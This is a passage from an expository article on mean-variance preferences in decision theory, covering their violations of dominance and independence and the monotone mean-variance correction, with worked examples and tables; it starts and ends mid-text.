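The agent ranks normal prospects exactly as U_θ does, and the U_θ of a prospect is the sure sum the agent considers equally good. Not every mean-variance rule matches a utility function in this way. Johnstone and Lindley report a condition from the economist John Chipman (1973) that a rule must satisfy to match some utility function over normal payoffs. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from the mean fails that condition.

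Some authors extend the defence to any location-scale family, a set of distributions obtained by shifting and stretching a single shape. Expected utility then depends only on the shift and the stretch, but U_θ can still violate dominance. Payoffs spread evenly between two limits form such a family. At θ = 2, a payoff spread evenly between 0 and 1 dollar scores 0.42, and one spread evenly between 0 and 10 dollars scores −3.33, though the second dominates the first. The normal family avoids this problem because stretching a normal distribution always makes large losses more likely.

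The defence also fails once the agent can alter a normal payoff. If θ = 0.1, a portfolio whose normal payoff has a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $10 has a score of 5. If the agent gives away whatever the portfolio pays above $20, the mean falls to 9.17 and the variance falls from 100 to 75.1, so the score rises to 5.41. Giving away that part of the payoff is the same as giving away a call option, the right to buy the portfolio for $20. The agent would pay someone up to 41 cents to take that option. For every θ, capping any normal payoff at 1/θ above its mean raises the score.

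An agent can leave the normal family without trading options. If a coin decides which of two normal payoffs someone receives, the combined payoff is usually not normal. Johnstone and Lindley call it self-defeating to allow only normal prospects, since anyone can toss a coin. Against this, Chipman and Baron argue that any risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who can divide money freely between two assets can ignore such lotteries. This investor prefers a portfolio split between the assets to a lottery that picks one of them with probabilities equal to the portfolio weights.

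But many lotteries are part of the assets themselves. A company's profits may depend on a lawsuit, competitors' reactions or a change in regulation. Suppose its profits are normally distributed apart from a 10% chance of winning an extra $50 in court, independent of the rest of the business. At θ = 0.1, the chance of winning lowers the score by 6.25, just as it would if the agent received it as a separate gift. Johnstone and Lindley suggest that one could regard every share in the stock market as such a mixture.

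### Mean-variance as an approximation

Harry Markowitz rejected the premise that mean-variance analysis needs either normal payoffs or quadratic utility. He held that expected utility is the right standard and that mean-variance approximates it well. *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility* (Markowitz, 2014) states the practical condition that a careful choice among efficient portfolios should come close to maximising expected utility for many risk-averse utility functions.

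The approximation replaces the utility function with a parabola that has the same value, slope and curvature at the mean. Expected utility is then roughly u(μ) + u″(μ)σ²/2. The sure sum with the same utility is roughly μ − (θ/2)σ², where θ = −u″(μ)/u′(μ). For someone with logarithmic utility, 1/θ equals mean wealth, so extra money in a state lowers the score only when the payoff there is more than twice the mean. With square-root utility, the payoff has to be more than three times the mean.

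Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, describes a test that he and Levy published in 1979. They calculated expected utility and a mean-variance approximation to it for the annual returns of 149 investment funds, and measured the correlation between the two. In the table, R is the return, and the middle column gives 1/θ as a percentage of the initial investment for a mean return of zero.

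| Utility function | Limit 1/θ above the mean | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| √(1 + R) | 200% | 0.999 |
| log(1 + R) | 100% | 0.997 |
| −e^(−3(1 + R)) | 33% | 0.949 |
| −e^(−5(1 + R)) | 20% | 0.855 |
| −e^(−10(1 + R)) | 10% | 0.447 |

The approximation is excellent when the limit is far above any likely return and poor when returns in ordinary good years exceed it. It is also worse when returns are more spread out. For logarithmic utility, the correlation was only 0.880 across the annual returns of 97 individual stocks, but 0.995 for their monthly returns and 0.998 for small portfolios of five or six stocks. Most of the later studies that Markowitz reviews agree. One found that the approximation works well for portfolios of ten call options each, but another found that it can fail for portfolios with heavy borrowing.

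Levy and Markowitz dismissed the last utility function in the table as pathologically risk averse. An investor with that function would prefer a sure return of 10% to an even chance of nothing or a blank cheque. This is odd, but the investor still values the gamble as much as a sure return of about 7%, whereas a mean-variance agent with θ = 10 would turn it down even if it were free. Markowitz can reply that he recommends the approximation only for returns that are not too spread out, which rules out blank cheques.

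High correlations across a list of funds are also weak evidence about what happens when someone searches for the portfolio with the highest score. If the search includes options, it will favour portfolios that give away large gains, because U_θ scores them too high. Markowitz's condition therefore depends on which prospects are available and on who makes the final choice. Both f and g count as efficient, because g has a higher mean and a higher variance. An attentive person choosing between them would pick g, but a program that maximises U_θ at θ = 2 would pick f.

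A practical advantage of Markowitz's method is that investors can choose from a list of efficient portfolios without knowing their own utility functions. Tobin made a similar point against Borch, joking that a businessman would not be amused to hear that "he should consult his utility and his subjective probabilities and then maximize". Markowitz also asks anyone who proposes another measure of risk either to reject expected utility or to show that the new measure approximates it better than variance does.

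### The separate failure of independence

Mean-variance preferences also violate the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory. The axiom requires an agent who is indifferent between two prospects to remain indifferent when each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportions. Johnstone and Lindley use a simple consequence of it that they call Buridan's axiom, after the fable of a donkey that starved because it could not choose between two bales of hay. Buridan's axiom says that an agent who is indifferent between two prospects should not mind choosing between them by coin toss.

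With θ = 0.1, an 80% chance of $25 has a mean of 20 and a variance of 100, so it scores 15. The agent is indifferent between this chance and a sure $15. If a coin decides between them, the score is only 14.69, and the agent would pay up to 31 cents to avoid the coin toss. In general, when a prospect with mean μ₁ comes up with probability α and one with mean μ₂ otherwise, the score falls short of the weighted average of their scores by

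(θ/2)α(1 − α)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

The shortfall arises because the agent's uncertainty about which mean will apply adds to the variance. All three prospects belong to G_θ. The combined prospect's highest payoff is 25, which is 7.50 above its mean of 17.50 and within the limit of 10. Independence can therefore fail where the score satisfies dominance, and any correction that agrees with U_θ throughout G_θ will have the same failure.

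| Preference | Respects dominance | Satisfies independence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance score U_θ | No | No |
| Expected quadratic utility, with no limit on payoffs | No | Yes |
| A monotone score that equals U_θ on G_θ | Yes | No |
| Expected square-root utility, for payoffs of zero or more | Yes | Yes |

Johnstone and Lindley ask what a rule based on mean and standard deviation would have to look like if it did satisfy Buridan's axiom. They assume that the agent's ranking changes smoothly, rises with the mean and falls with the standard deviation, and that a high enough mean can make up for any standard deviation. Starting from a sure sum μ₀ and an equally good risky prospect with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, they find that every mixture of the two lies on a circle. On a graph with the standard deviation across and the mean upwards, its centre is at a standard deviation of zero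 and a mean of μ₀ + ρ, where the radius is

ρ = ½[σ₁²/(μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₁ − μ₀)]

In the example with the sure $15, ρ is 12.5 and the centre is at a mean of $27.50, the bliss point of the quadratic utility function that makes the agent indifferent between the sure $15 and the 80% chance of $25. No prospect with a standard deviation above 12.5 can be as good as the sure $15, however high its mean. This contradicts the assumption that a high enough mean can make up for any standard deviation. Johnstone and Lindley conclude that no such rule can rank all prospects, though one can work if it excludes those with high means.

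Their proof does not refer to individual payoffs, so, as they note, it cannot detect the problem with a toss for 61 or 3 against one for 45 or −5. They needed a separate argument to exclude payoffs above the bliss point. The two faults also differ in how much harm they do. An agent who pays 30 cents to replace the coin toss with a sure $15 gets some protection for the money, unlike the holder of g. The agent ends up with $14.70, which is less than they would have had in most cases but more than the nothing they might have received.

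### Can an agent reasonably reject dominance?

Johnstone and Lindley point out that the axioms of expected utility theory allow utility to fall as money increases, and that economists add the preference for more money as a further assumption. A person with a genuine bliss point of $35 could consistently refuse ticket B. But since the payoff is money, that person could also take B and give away anything above $35. Similarly, a holder of g can turn it into f by giving away a dollar in the fourth state. Preferring f makes sense only if the agent cannot get rid of the dollar or expects to do something foolish with it.

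More money can sometimes come with consequences that leave an agent worse off. A lottery winner may attract unwelcome attention that giving the money away would not end, and a manager who reports an unusually good year may face a higher target the next. In these cases, the amount of money leaves out part of what happens to the agent. Once the payoff includes the attention or the higher target, g may no longer be at least as good as f in every state, in which case preferring f does not violate dominance. Markowitz's 1959 book allows for something similar, with utility functions that depend on things besides the portfolio's value, such as other sources of income.

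However, effects of this kind do not generally justify U_θ. The trouble that comes with winning a prize depends on what the winner receives, not on what they would have received in some other state. Under U_θ, the value of extra money in one state also depends on the payoffs in the others. At θ = 2, the marginal value of money in the fourth state of f is −2. If the first three states each paid $3 more, it would be 2.5, even though nothing in the fourth state has changed.

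One kind of cost does fit the formula. Because variance is an average of squared distances from the mean, the score is also the mean of

f − (θ/2)(f − E[f])²

An agent who loses (θ/2)(f − E[f])² dollars whenever the payoff differs from its expected value, and who cares only about the average of what is left, ranks prospects exactly as U_θ does. At θ = 2, this agent ends up with $1.75 in the fourth state of f but loses 6 cents in the fourth state of g, so g does not dominate f once the cost is included. A firm that has hired staff and arranged loans based on a forecast might face a somewhat similar cost when it earns more than it planned, but an ordinary investor who earns an unexpected $5 does not lose more than $5 because of it.

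## The least change that restores monotonicity

Anyone who holds g can turn it into f by giving away a dollar in the fourth state. The mean-variance score leaves this option out. One correction is to give each prospect the best mean-variance score its holder could reach by giving part of it away:

V_θ(f) = sup U_θ(f − Y), over all gifts Y ≥ 0

Here "sup" stands for supremum, the lowest number that the score cannot exceed, whatever the gift. The gift may differ from state to state but can never be negative, so the holder cannot add money in any state. Černý and colleagues define the monotone mean-variance score this way. Maccheroni and colleagues, who proposed it in 2004, derived it instead from an agent who takes a pessimistic view of the probabilities.

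V_θ is monotone. Suppose g pays at least as much as f in every state. The holder of g can give away the difference g − f and then reach any payoff that the holder of f can reach by giving money away. The best score reachable from g is therefore at least as high as the best score reachable from f.

### The best gift is a cap

The holder of a payoff f gains by giving money away in states where its marginal value is negative, which are the states where f exceeds its mean by more than 1/θ. Under the best gift, the marginal value must end at exactly zero in every state where the holder gives something away, because otherwise a slightly larger or smaller gift would be better. These states therefore all end with the same payoff κ, which is 1/θ above the new mean, and no other state has a higher payoff. The best gift thus caps the payoff at κ, leaving min(f, κ).

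To find κ, write (κ − f)⁺ for the amount by which f falls short of κ, counting it as zero where f is higher. The average shortfall is the distance from the cap to the mean of what remains, so it has to equal 1/θ:

E[(κ − f)⁺] = 1/θ

The average shortfall shrinks to zero as κ falls and grows without limit as κ rises, so exactly one κ solves the equation. A larger θ gives a lower cap. If f belongs to G_θ, the solution is E[f] + 1/θ, which is at or above the highest payoff, so the cap removes nothing.

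The exact formula for a change in the score confirms that no other gift does better. Let h = min(f, κ), and let h + z be anything else the holder of f could reach. The marginal value of money at h works out to θ(κ − f)⁺, which is zero in every state where f exceeds the cap. In the remaining states h already equals f, so z cannot be positive there. The first term of the formula, E[θ(κ − f)⁺z], is therefore at most zero, and the penalty on the variance of z can only subtract more. It follows that

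V_θ(f) = U_θ(min(f, κ))

For the prospect f that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 dollars, with θ = 2, the average shortfall has to be 0.50. A cap of 2 gives 0.25 and a cap of 3 gives 0.75. Between these levels only the first two states fall short, so the equation is

[(κ − 1) + (κ − 2)]/4 = 0.50

and κ = 2.50. The capped prospect pays 1, 2, 2.50 and 2.50. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 0.375, so V_θ(f) = 1.625. Since g differs from f only in the fourth state, where both pay more than 2.50, it has the same cap and the same score.

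The cap is 2.50, although at first only payoffs above 3 have a negative marginal value. This limit falls with the mean, which is 2.50 for f. Cutting the fourth payoff to 3 lowers the mean to 2.25 and the limit to 2.75. Cutting the third and fourth payoffs to 2.75 lowers the limit to 2.625, and each further round halves the remaining distance to the cap.

The next table varies the fourth payoff while the first three stay at 1, 2 and 3.

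| Payoff in state 4 | U_θ at θ = 2 | Cap κ | V_θ at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.33 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 2.50 | 1.625 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.625 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.50 | 1.625 |
| 10 | −8.50 | 2.50 | 1.625 |

An agent who uses V_θ would no longer pay 68 cents to exchange g for f, because f less 68 cents scores only 0.945. The agent would still make the exchange for free, since f and g now score the same. Wang and Chen (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, extend the correction to a class of scores that always rise with the extra dollar.

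### The free chance again

For a prospect that pays x dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise, a cap between zero and x falls short only in the losing states, where it falls short by the whole of κ. The equation becomes (1 − p)κ = 1/θ, so

κ = 1/(θ(1 − p))

This is the size of gain at which the mean-variance score peaked. Up to this size V_θ and U_θ are equal. Beyond it U_θ falls, while V_θ stays at its highest value,

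p/(2θ(1 − p))

which is the odds of winning divided by 2θ. With p = 1/2 and θ = 2, the score rises until the gain is 1 dollar and then stays at 0.25. The table gives the scores of a free chance of $100 at θ = 0.1.

| Chance p | Cap κ | U_θ for $100 | V_θ for $100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10.10 | −3.95 | 0.05 |
| 10% | $11.11 | −35.00 | 0.56 |
| 50% | $20.00 | −75.00 | 5.00 |
| 79% | $47.62 | −3.95 | 18.81 |
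| 90% | $100.00 | 45.00 | 45.00 |

Free chances of a gain now never have negative scores, so the agent never refuses them. The scores in the last column also rise with the chance of winning, as first-order dominance requires.

### Why no smaller change would do

Černý and colleagues call V_θ the "minimal monotone modification" of the mean-variance score. This claim has several precise versions, all with short proofs.

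First, V_θ equals U_θ on the domain of monotonicity, G_θ. If f belongs to G_θ, no state has a negative marginal value, so no gift raises the score.

Second, V_θ is the smallest monotone score that is nowhere below U_θ. It is nowhere below U_θ because the holder may give away nothing. Let W be any other monotone score with this property. For every gift Y,

W(f) ≥ W(f − Y) ≥ U_θ(f − Y)

The first inequality holds because W is monotone, and the second because W is never below U_θ. Since W(f) is at least as high as the score after any gift, it is at least V_θ(f).

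Third, V_θ is the closest to U_θ among the monotone scores that agree with U_θ on G_θ. Let W now be any score of this kind, with no assumption about how it compares with U_θ elsewhere. The highest payoff of a capped prospect is exactly 1/θ above its mean, so min(f, κ) belongs to G_θ and W has to give it the same score as U_θ does. Therefore

W(f) ≥ W(min(f, κ)) = U_θ(min(f, κ)) = V_θ(f) ≥ U_θ(f)

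At every prospect, W is at least as far above U_θ as V_θ is. The abstract of the published 2009 article describes V_θ more loosely as "the best approximation of the mean-variance functional among those which are monotonic". That is false without the condition on G_θ. Subtracting 0.20 from V_θ everywhere leaves a monotone score, and at θ = 2 this score is closer to U_θ at both f and g, with the gap at f shrinking from 0.375 to 0.175. But it also creates a gap of 0.20 at every prospect in G_θ, where there was none.

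The second proof does not rely on any property of variance. Filipović and Kupper (2006), in *Monotone and Cash-Invariant Convex Functions and Hulls*, apply the same construction to a wide class of scores and call the result the monotone hull. They work with risk measures, for which a lower number is better, so their hull lies below the original function rather than above it.

### Why the correction cannot lower the scores

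Someone who thinks U_θ is too generous might want to restore monotonicity by lowering the score of f instead of raising the score of g. Suppose a monotone score W does this everywhere, so that it never exceeds U_θ. At θ = 2, raising the fourth payoff of f to 10 lowers U_θ to −8.50, so W must give the improved prospect −8.50 or less. Since W is monotone, it cannot score f any higher. If the fourth payoff is raised to 100 instead, U_θ is about −1,775, and the same reasoning limits W's score for f to about −1,775.

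For any prospect f, the penalty on a gain added in some states but not all grows with the square of the gain, so U_θ falls without limit and no finite W(f) is low enough. A monotone score must therefore be above U_θ at some prospects, though it can be below U_θ at others.

In the 2004 draft, Maccheroni and colleagues call V_θ the "most cautious" monotone score that extends U_θ from G_θ. The comparison is only with other such extensions. V_θ never values a prospect less than U_θ does and sometimes values it more. Filipović and Kupper prove that scoring each prospect by its worst payoff is the most cautious of all monotone, cash-invariant scores that give a sure zero the score zero.

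### What survives and what changes

The corrected score is still cash-invariant. If the agent receives a sure amount c in addition to f, they can make the same gifts as before and keep c dollars more, so both the cap and the score rise by c. Filipović and Kupper prove that the monotone hull of any cash-invariant score is cash-invariant.

V_θ is also concave, which means that a portfolio split between two prospects scores at least the weighted average of their scores. U_θ is concave because mixing payoffs state by state never produces more variance than the weighted average of the two variances. V_θ is concave because U_θ is. If the agent gives away the same mixture of the two prospects' best gifts, the U_θ score of what remains of the portfolio is at least the weighted average of the prospects' V_θ scores, and the portfolio's own best gift may raise the score further.

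Both scores respond to a change of scale in the same way. As Černý and colleagues note, V_θ(f) equals the score of θf at θ = 1, divided by θ. Someone who switches from dollars to cents has to divide θ by 100, and the score becomes 100 times as large.

Monotonicity and cash invariance together ensure that V_θ(f) is at least the worst payoff of f, because f pays at least that much in every state. V_θ(f) also never exceeds the mean of f, since neither a gift nor a penalty on variance can raise the value above the mean. U_θ(f), however, can fall below the worst payoff. At θ = 10, it is −3.75, although f never pays less than a dollar. At the same θ, the cap is 1.40 and V_θ(f) is 1.15. As θ grows further, V_θ(f) approaches 1 while U_θ(f) falls without limit.

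The correction also raises the score of f, from 1.25 to 1.625, because f is outside G_θ at θ = 2. U_θ preferred 1, 2, 2.50 and 2.50 to f, and this preference was the same kind of reversal as the one involving g. The higher score affects choices in which neither option dominates. Offered f or a sure $1.50, the agent takes the $1.50 under U_θ but takes f after the correction.

The mean and variance no longer determine the score. Borch's four tickets show how large the difference can be. On a coin toss, ticket A pays 25 or −5 and ticket B pays 45 or −5. Tickets C and D both pay 13.75 with probability 16/17, and otherwise C pays −50 and D pays 120. The table uses θ = 0.05, at which U_θ gives all four tickets the same score.

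| Ticket | Mean | Standard deviation | U_θ | Cap κ | V_θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 4.375 | 30 | 4.375 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 4.375 | 35 | 5.000 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 4.375 | 30 | 4.375 |
| D | 20 | 25 | 4.375 | 35 | 14.375 |

B now scores higher than A, and D higher than C, as dominance requires. D also scores far higher than B, although the two have the same mean and variance. Most of D's variance comes from a rare gain, and the cap removes most of that variance. B can lose 5 dollars half the time, and giving money away cannot change that. The drawback is that the agent needs to know the whole distribution below the cap, rather than just the mean and variance.

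V_θ is also defined for some prospects to which the mean-variance formula does not apply. Černý (2019) shows that V_θ remains finite however large the possible gains are, provided the losses have a finite average square. In the St Petersburg gamble, for example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The mean is infinite, so U_θ is undefined. At θ = 0.1, the cap is about $14.86 and V_θ is about 3.96.

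### Is the smallest change the right one?

One argument for V_θ does not depend on its being the smallest change. Filipović and Kupper consider an insurance company whose regulator uses a formula to set the company's required capital. If the formula is not monotone, the company may be able to reduce the requirement by passing some of its possible gains to its holding company or its shareholders. The part it passes on cannot lose money, so nobody needs to hold capital against it. The lowest requirement the company can reach this way is the monotone hull of the regulator's formula. Filipović and Kupper conclude that the company can use the hull in place of the formula from the start.

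The gifts in this case are real, and the owners keep the money. An investor choosing between f and g has nobody in particular to give money to and no formula to satisfy. If the investor adopts V_θ, the gift is only a step in the calculation, and the holder of g still receives $5 in the fourth state. The investor therefore needs some other reason to score g as if it paid $2.50 there.

The prospect that pays 1, 2, 2.50 and 2.50 is in G_θ, and U_θ gives it a score of 1.625. Both f and g dominate it, so a monotone score that agrees with U_θ on G_θ must give each of them at least 1.625. Dominance alone still allows higher scores. The prospect that pays 2, 4, 4 and 4 is also in G_θ, dominates f and scores 2.75, so f could score anything from 1.625 to 2.75. The top of this range is above the mean of f, which is too high for a risk-averse agent.

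Requiring the score to be concave as well removes the remaining freedom. Start from the capped prospect 1, 2, 2.50 and 2.50 and add back a fraction s of what the cap removed from f. The mean-variance score is then

1.625 − 0.375s²

When s is slightly below zero, the holder gives away a little more than the cap requires, and the prospect is still in G_θ. Any score that agrees with U_θ on G_θ must therefore follow this curve up to s = 0, where the curve is level. Beyond that point, concavity prevents the score from rising and monotonicity prevents it from falling, so it must stay at 1.625 until s = 1, where the prospect is f.

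The same reasoning works for other prospects, because the marginal value of money in every capped state falls to zero as one approaches the capped prospect from inside G_θ. So V_θ is the only concave and monotone score that agrees with U_θ on G_θ. This uniqueness is a better argument for V_θ than minimality, since an agent may want concavity and monotonicity for their own sake. It also means a concave score that always rises with extra gains must differ from U_θ somewhere inside G_θ.

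The argument depends on how good the scores on G_θ are. Maccheroni and colleagues describe G_θ as the domain where mean-variance preferences are "economically meaningful", but respecting dominance is a low standard. At θ = 0.1, raising the prize in a free coin toss from $19 to $20 stays within G_θ and adds only 1.25 cents to the score, although the player collects the extra dollar half the time. Someone who finds this too little has a reason to change the scores inside G_θ too, and will not object to a larger correction because of its size.

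U_θ respects dominance among normal payoffs, and an investor who trusts it there might prefer a correction that keeps those scores. V_θ changes them; for example, at θ = 0.1, a normal payoff with a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $10 scores 5 under U_θ but 5.42 under V_θ. Capping this payoff at about $19 gives a payoff in G_θ that U_θ scores at 5.42. The original dominates the capped version, so a monotone score that agrees with U_θ on G_θ must give the original at least 5.42. No monotone score can therefore agree with U_θ on both G_θ and the normal payoffs.

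Another correction scores a prospect by the sure sum that an agent with the utility function 1 − e^(−θx) considers equally good. This score is strictly monotone and equals that of U_θ for all normally distributed payoffs. At θ = 2 it is 1.6206 for f and 1.6215 for g, which ranks them correctly and is within half a cent of V_θ for both. Inside G_θ, however, it generally differs from U_θ. Which of the two corrections is smaller therefore depends on which prospects' scores one wants to preserve.

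The low limit that V_θ places on the value of free chances comes mostly from the choice of θ, which weakens it as an objection to V_θ. At θ = 0.1, the agent values a free coin toss for a million dollars at $5, so it would rather have a sure $6. But the exponential agent with the same θ values that toss at only $6.93, even though it always wants more money. With θ = 0.001, an agent using V_θ would value the toss at $500.

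The smallest correction can be much less satisfactory when the score is instead the mean minus k times the standard deviation. Filipović and Kupper show that the monotone hull of this score equals the original when no payoff exceeds the mean by more than the standard deviation divided by k. With k = 1, a 49% chance of a million dollars fails this condition, and its score is negative whatever the size of the prize. The holder therefore does best by giving away the entire prize, which makes the corrected score zero and leaves the agent indifferent between a 49% chance of a million dollars and nothing.

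## The same correction as pessimistic belief and as capped utility

Two other definitions of V_θ don't involve gifts. Maccheroni and colleagues originally defined it as the score given by an investor who distrusts the probabilities and assumes the worst within reason. It can also be defined using a quadratic utility function that stays flat after its peak. Both definitions give every prospect the same score as the cap does.

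### The worst case at a price

Let P be the reference probabilities, the ones used so far for every mean and variance. The agent also considers other probabilities Q. For each Q, the agent works out the expected payoff and adds a charge that grows as Q moves away from P. The score is the lowest total:

V_θ(f) = min over Q of {E^Q[f] + (1/2θ)C(Q‖P)}

C is the relative Gini concentration index. To calculate it, divide each state's probability under Q by its probability under P. The result is the state's weight Y, so a weight of 2 means that Q makes the state twice as likely. The weights average 1 under P, and the index is their variance:

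C(Q‖P) = E[Y²] − 1

This measure, known in statistics as the chi-square divergence, is zero when Q equals P and infinite if Q gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under P. With four states that are equally likely under P, its maximum is 3, reached when Q puts all its probability on one state.

The table applies the formula with θ = 2 to the prospect f that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 dollars. One entry in the last row is negative, so the row is not a set of probabilities.

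| Probabilities of states 1 to 4 | Expected payoff | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 1.625 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 1, 0.50, 0, −0.50 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Putting all the probability on the worst state incurs too large a penalty to give the lowest total. The minimum over genuine probabilities is 1.625, the same V_θ(f) as before. The probabilities that attain it assign zero to the fourth state, the only one where f and g differ, so g has the same score. The formula also shows that V_θ is monotone, since raising a payoff cannot lower the total for any Q.

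### Mean-variance as the same minimum with negative weights

The last row of the table gives 1.25, which is U_θ(f). This is no coincidence, as Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2026), in *Cash-Invariant Hull Representation of Divergence Preferences*, show by completing a square. For any weights Y that average 1, whether or not some are negative,

E[fY] + (1/2θ)Var[Y] = U_θ(f) + (1/2θ)E[(Y − 1 + θ(f − E[f]))²]

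This follows from expanding the square on the right, which gives Var[Y] + θ²Var[f] + 2θE[(Y − 1)(f − E[f])]. Since E[Y] = 1, the last term equals 2θ(E[fY] − E[f]). After division by 2θ, the terms in E[f] and Var[f] cancel those in U_θ(f), leaving the left-hand side.

The squared term is never negative, and it is zero only if

Y = 1 − θ(f − E[f])

These weights are the marginal values of money in each state. The lowest total is therefore U_θ(f) if the agent may use negative weights. For f, the marginal values are 4, 2, 0 and −2, which correspond to the probabilities in the last row. An extra dollar in the fourth state lowers the expected payoff by 50 cents because that state has a probability of −0.50. For g, its probability is −0.875.

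The correction forbids negative weights, so the agent must use the permitted weights closest to the marginal values, measured by average squared distance. Here those weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0. Only replacing −2 with zero would give 4, 2, 0 and 0, which average 1.5 instead of the required 1. The average squared distance between the permitted weights and the marginal values is 1.5, and multiplying it by 1/(2θ) gives 0.375, the gap between U_θ(f) and V_θ(f).

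Maccheroni and colleagues solve the problem for any f. At the minimum, f + Y/θ must be the same in every state with a positive weight, because otherwise moving some weight from a state where it is higher to one where it is lower would reduce the total. Call this common level κ. States with no weight pay at least κ, so the weights are

Y = θ(κ − f)⁺

The weights θ(κ − f)⁺ average 1 only if the average shortfall of f below κ is 1/θ, which is the equation for the cap. They also equal the marginal value of money at the capped payoff, so the squared term vanishes for min(f, κ). The total for the capped payoff is therefore its mean-variance score. The total for f is the same, because the weight is zero wherever f exceeds the cap.

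### Variational preferences

Minimising over probabilities also connects V_θ to a wider theory of decisions. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, study agents who rank prospects by

min over Q of {E^Q[u(f)] + c(Q)}

In this formula, the utility function u represents the agent's attitude to risk, where the probabilities are known. The function c represents the agent's attitude to ambiguity, where the agent is unsure which probabilities are right. Different choices of c give several well-known decision rules.

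| Preference | Utility u | Charge for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any | Zero for P, infinite for the rest |
| Maxmin expected utility (Gilboa and Schmeidler) | Any | Zero within a chosen set, infinite outside |
| Multiplier preferences (Hansen and Sargent) | Any | Proportional to relative entropy |
| Monotone mean-variance | Linear | (1/2θ) times the Gini index |

Strzalecki (2007), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, lists the axioms behind this class, which include monotonicity, uncertainty aversion and weak certainty independence. Uncertainty aversion means that an agent who is indifferent between two prospects likes a mixture of them at least as much. Weak certainty independence means that if two prospects are each mixed with the same sure payoff in the same proportions, replacing that payoff with another sure payoff doesn't change how the agent ranks the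 mixtures. When utility is linear, these last two axioms correspond to concavity and cash invariance, respectively. Strzalecki also counts Markowitz's and Tobin's mean-variance preferences as members of the class, but they belong to it only on G_θ, where they are monotone.

The macroeconomists Hansen and Sargent wanted to describe decision makers who worry that their model of the economy is wrong. Their penalty uses relative entropy, the average of log Y under Q. If utility is linear and the penalty is 1/θ times the entropy, the score is the sure sum that the exponential agent with the same θ considers as good as the gamble. For f at θ = 2, the worst probabilities are about 86.5%, 11.7%, 1.6% and 0.2%. No state drops to zero, because as a state's probability approaches zero, the penalty for each further small reduction grows without limit relative to the size of the reduction. With the Gini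 index this ratio stays bounded, so V_θ can disregard a state completely.

Strzalecki proves that the multiplier preferences are the variational preferences that also satisfy three conditions from the statistician Leonard Savage. One is the sure-thing principle. If two prospects pay the same in some state, the ranking between them should not depend on that common payment. Monotone mean-variance violates this principle. With three equally likely states and θ = 0.1, the agent prefers a prospect that pays 4, 4 and 0 to one that pays 0, 12 and 0, by a score of 2.49 to 2.40. If both prospects instead pay 12 in the third state, the preference reverses, because 0, 12 and 12 scores 6.40 while 4, 4 and 12 scores 5.96. All four prospects belong to G_θ, so the plain mean-variance score also violates the principle.

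### Does distrust of the probabilities explain the score?

Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choices that no single set of probabilities can explain. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather bet on the urn with known contents. If they thought red was less likely than one half in the unknown urn, they should bet on black there.

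Variational preferences allow for this because the agent values known odds by expected utility and is pessimistic only about unknown odds. With linear utility and θ = 0.1, a $100 bet on the known urn is worth $50. The same bet on the unknown urn is worth only $5 if the reference probability of each colour is one half. On this reading, θ measures how much the agent distrusts P, and an agent who ignores a very high payoff does so out of fear that it will never come.

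This interpretation is reasonable for share prices, whose probabilities people have to estimate, but less convincing for a coin that everyone knows to be fair. V_θ values a $100 toss of that coin at $5 too, even though the probabilities are known, whereas an agent with linear utility who is averse only to ambiguity would pay $50 for it. Modelling an investor who also dislikes known risks would require a curved utility function, and the result would no longer be the monotone mean-variance score.

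If the reference probabilities cover every event, V_θ depends only on how likely each payoff is under P, so it assigns the same value to matching bets on the two urns. Ellsberg's pattern appears only when the agent handles known odds separately. Strzalecki makes a similar point about multiplier preferences by comparing two people. One trusts the probabilities and has the utility function −e^(−x), while the other has linear utility and distrusts the probabilities, with an entropy penalty. Unless someone offers them lotteries with known odds, they make the same choices, so an observer can't distinguish caution about risk from doubt about the model.

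The "belief" also changes with the prospect. An agent who holds f disregards the third and fourth states. If the payoffs came in reverse order (4, 3, 2, 1), the same agent would disregard the first and second. Strzalecki describes the usual interpretation as a game in which the agent moves first and "Nature" then picks the probabilities, subject to a penalty, to do as much harm as possible. Few people think the world works like that, so the worst-case Q is better understood as a way of being careful than as an opinion about the states.

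Pessimism also doesn't explain why the penalty on alternative beliefs should be the Gini index, since a pessimist could equally well use entropy. Maccheroni and colleagues doubted in 2006 that any meaningful axioms would single out entropy, but Strzalecki later found some. The reason to use the Gini index here is that it reproduces the variance penalty on G_θ, which matters only to an agent who already accepts that penalty there.

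### A sure part and a capped remainder

The other route keeps the probabilities fixed and changes the utility of money. Černý, in *Monotone Mean-Variance*, a set of lecture slides, presents it as a separate attempt to repair quadratic utility, which he had begun in 2003. The agent splits a prospect f into a sure amount c, which counts at face value, and the remainder f − c, which may be negative. A capped quadratic utility function applies to the remainder:

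u(x) = x − (θ/2)x² for x up to 1/θ, and 1/(2θ) for any larger x

The curve rises to its bliss point at 1/θ and then stays flat instead of turning down. The agent chooses the c that gives the highest total:

V_θ(f) = max over c of {c + E[u(f − c)]}

Ben-Tal and Teboulle call a score of this form an optimized certainty equivalent. It can be read as the choice of someone who will receive f later and must decide how much to spend now. Spending c is worth c, but it leaves only f − c for later, which is a debt if f turns out to be less than c.

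Without the flat part, the total would be

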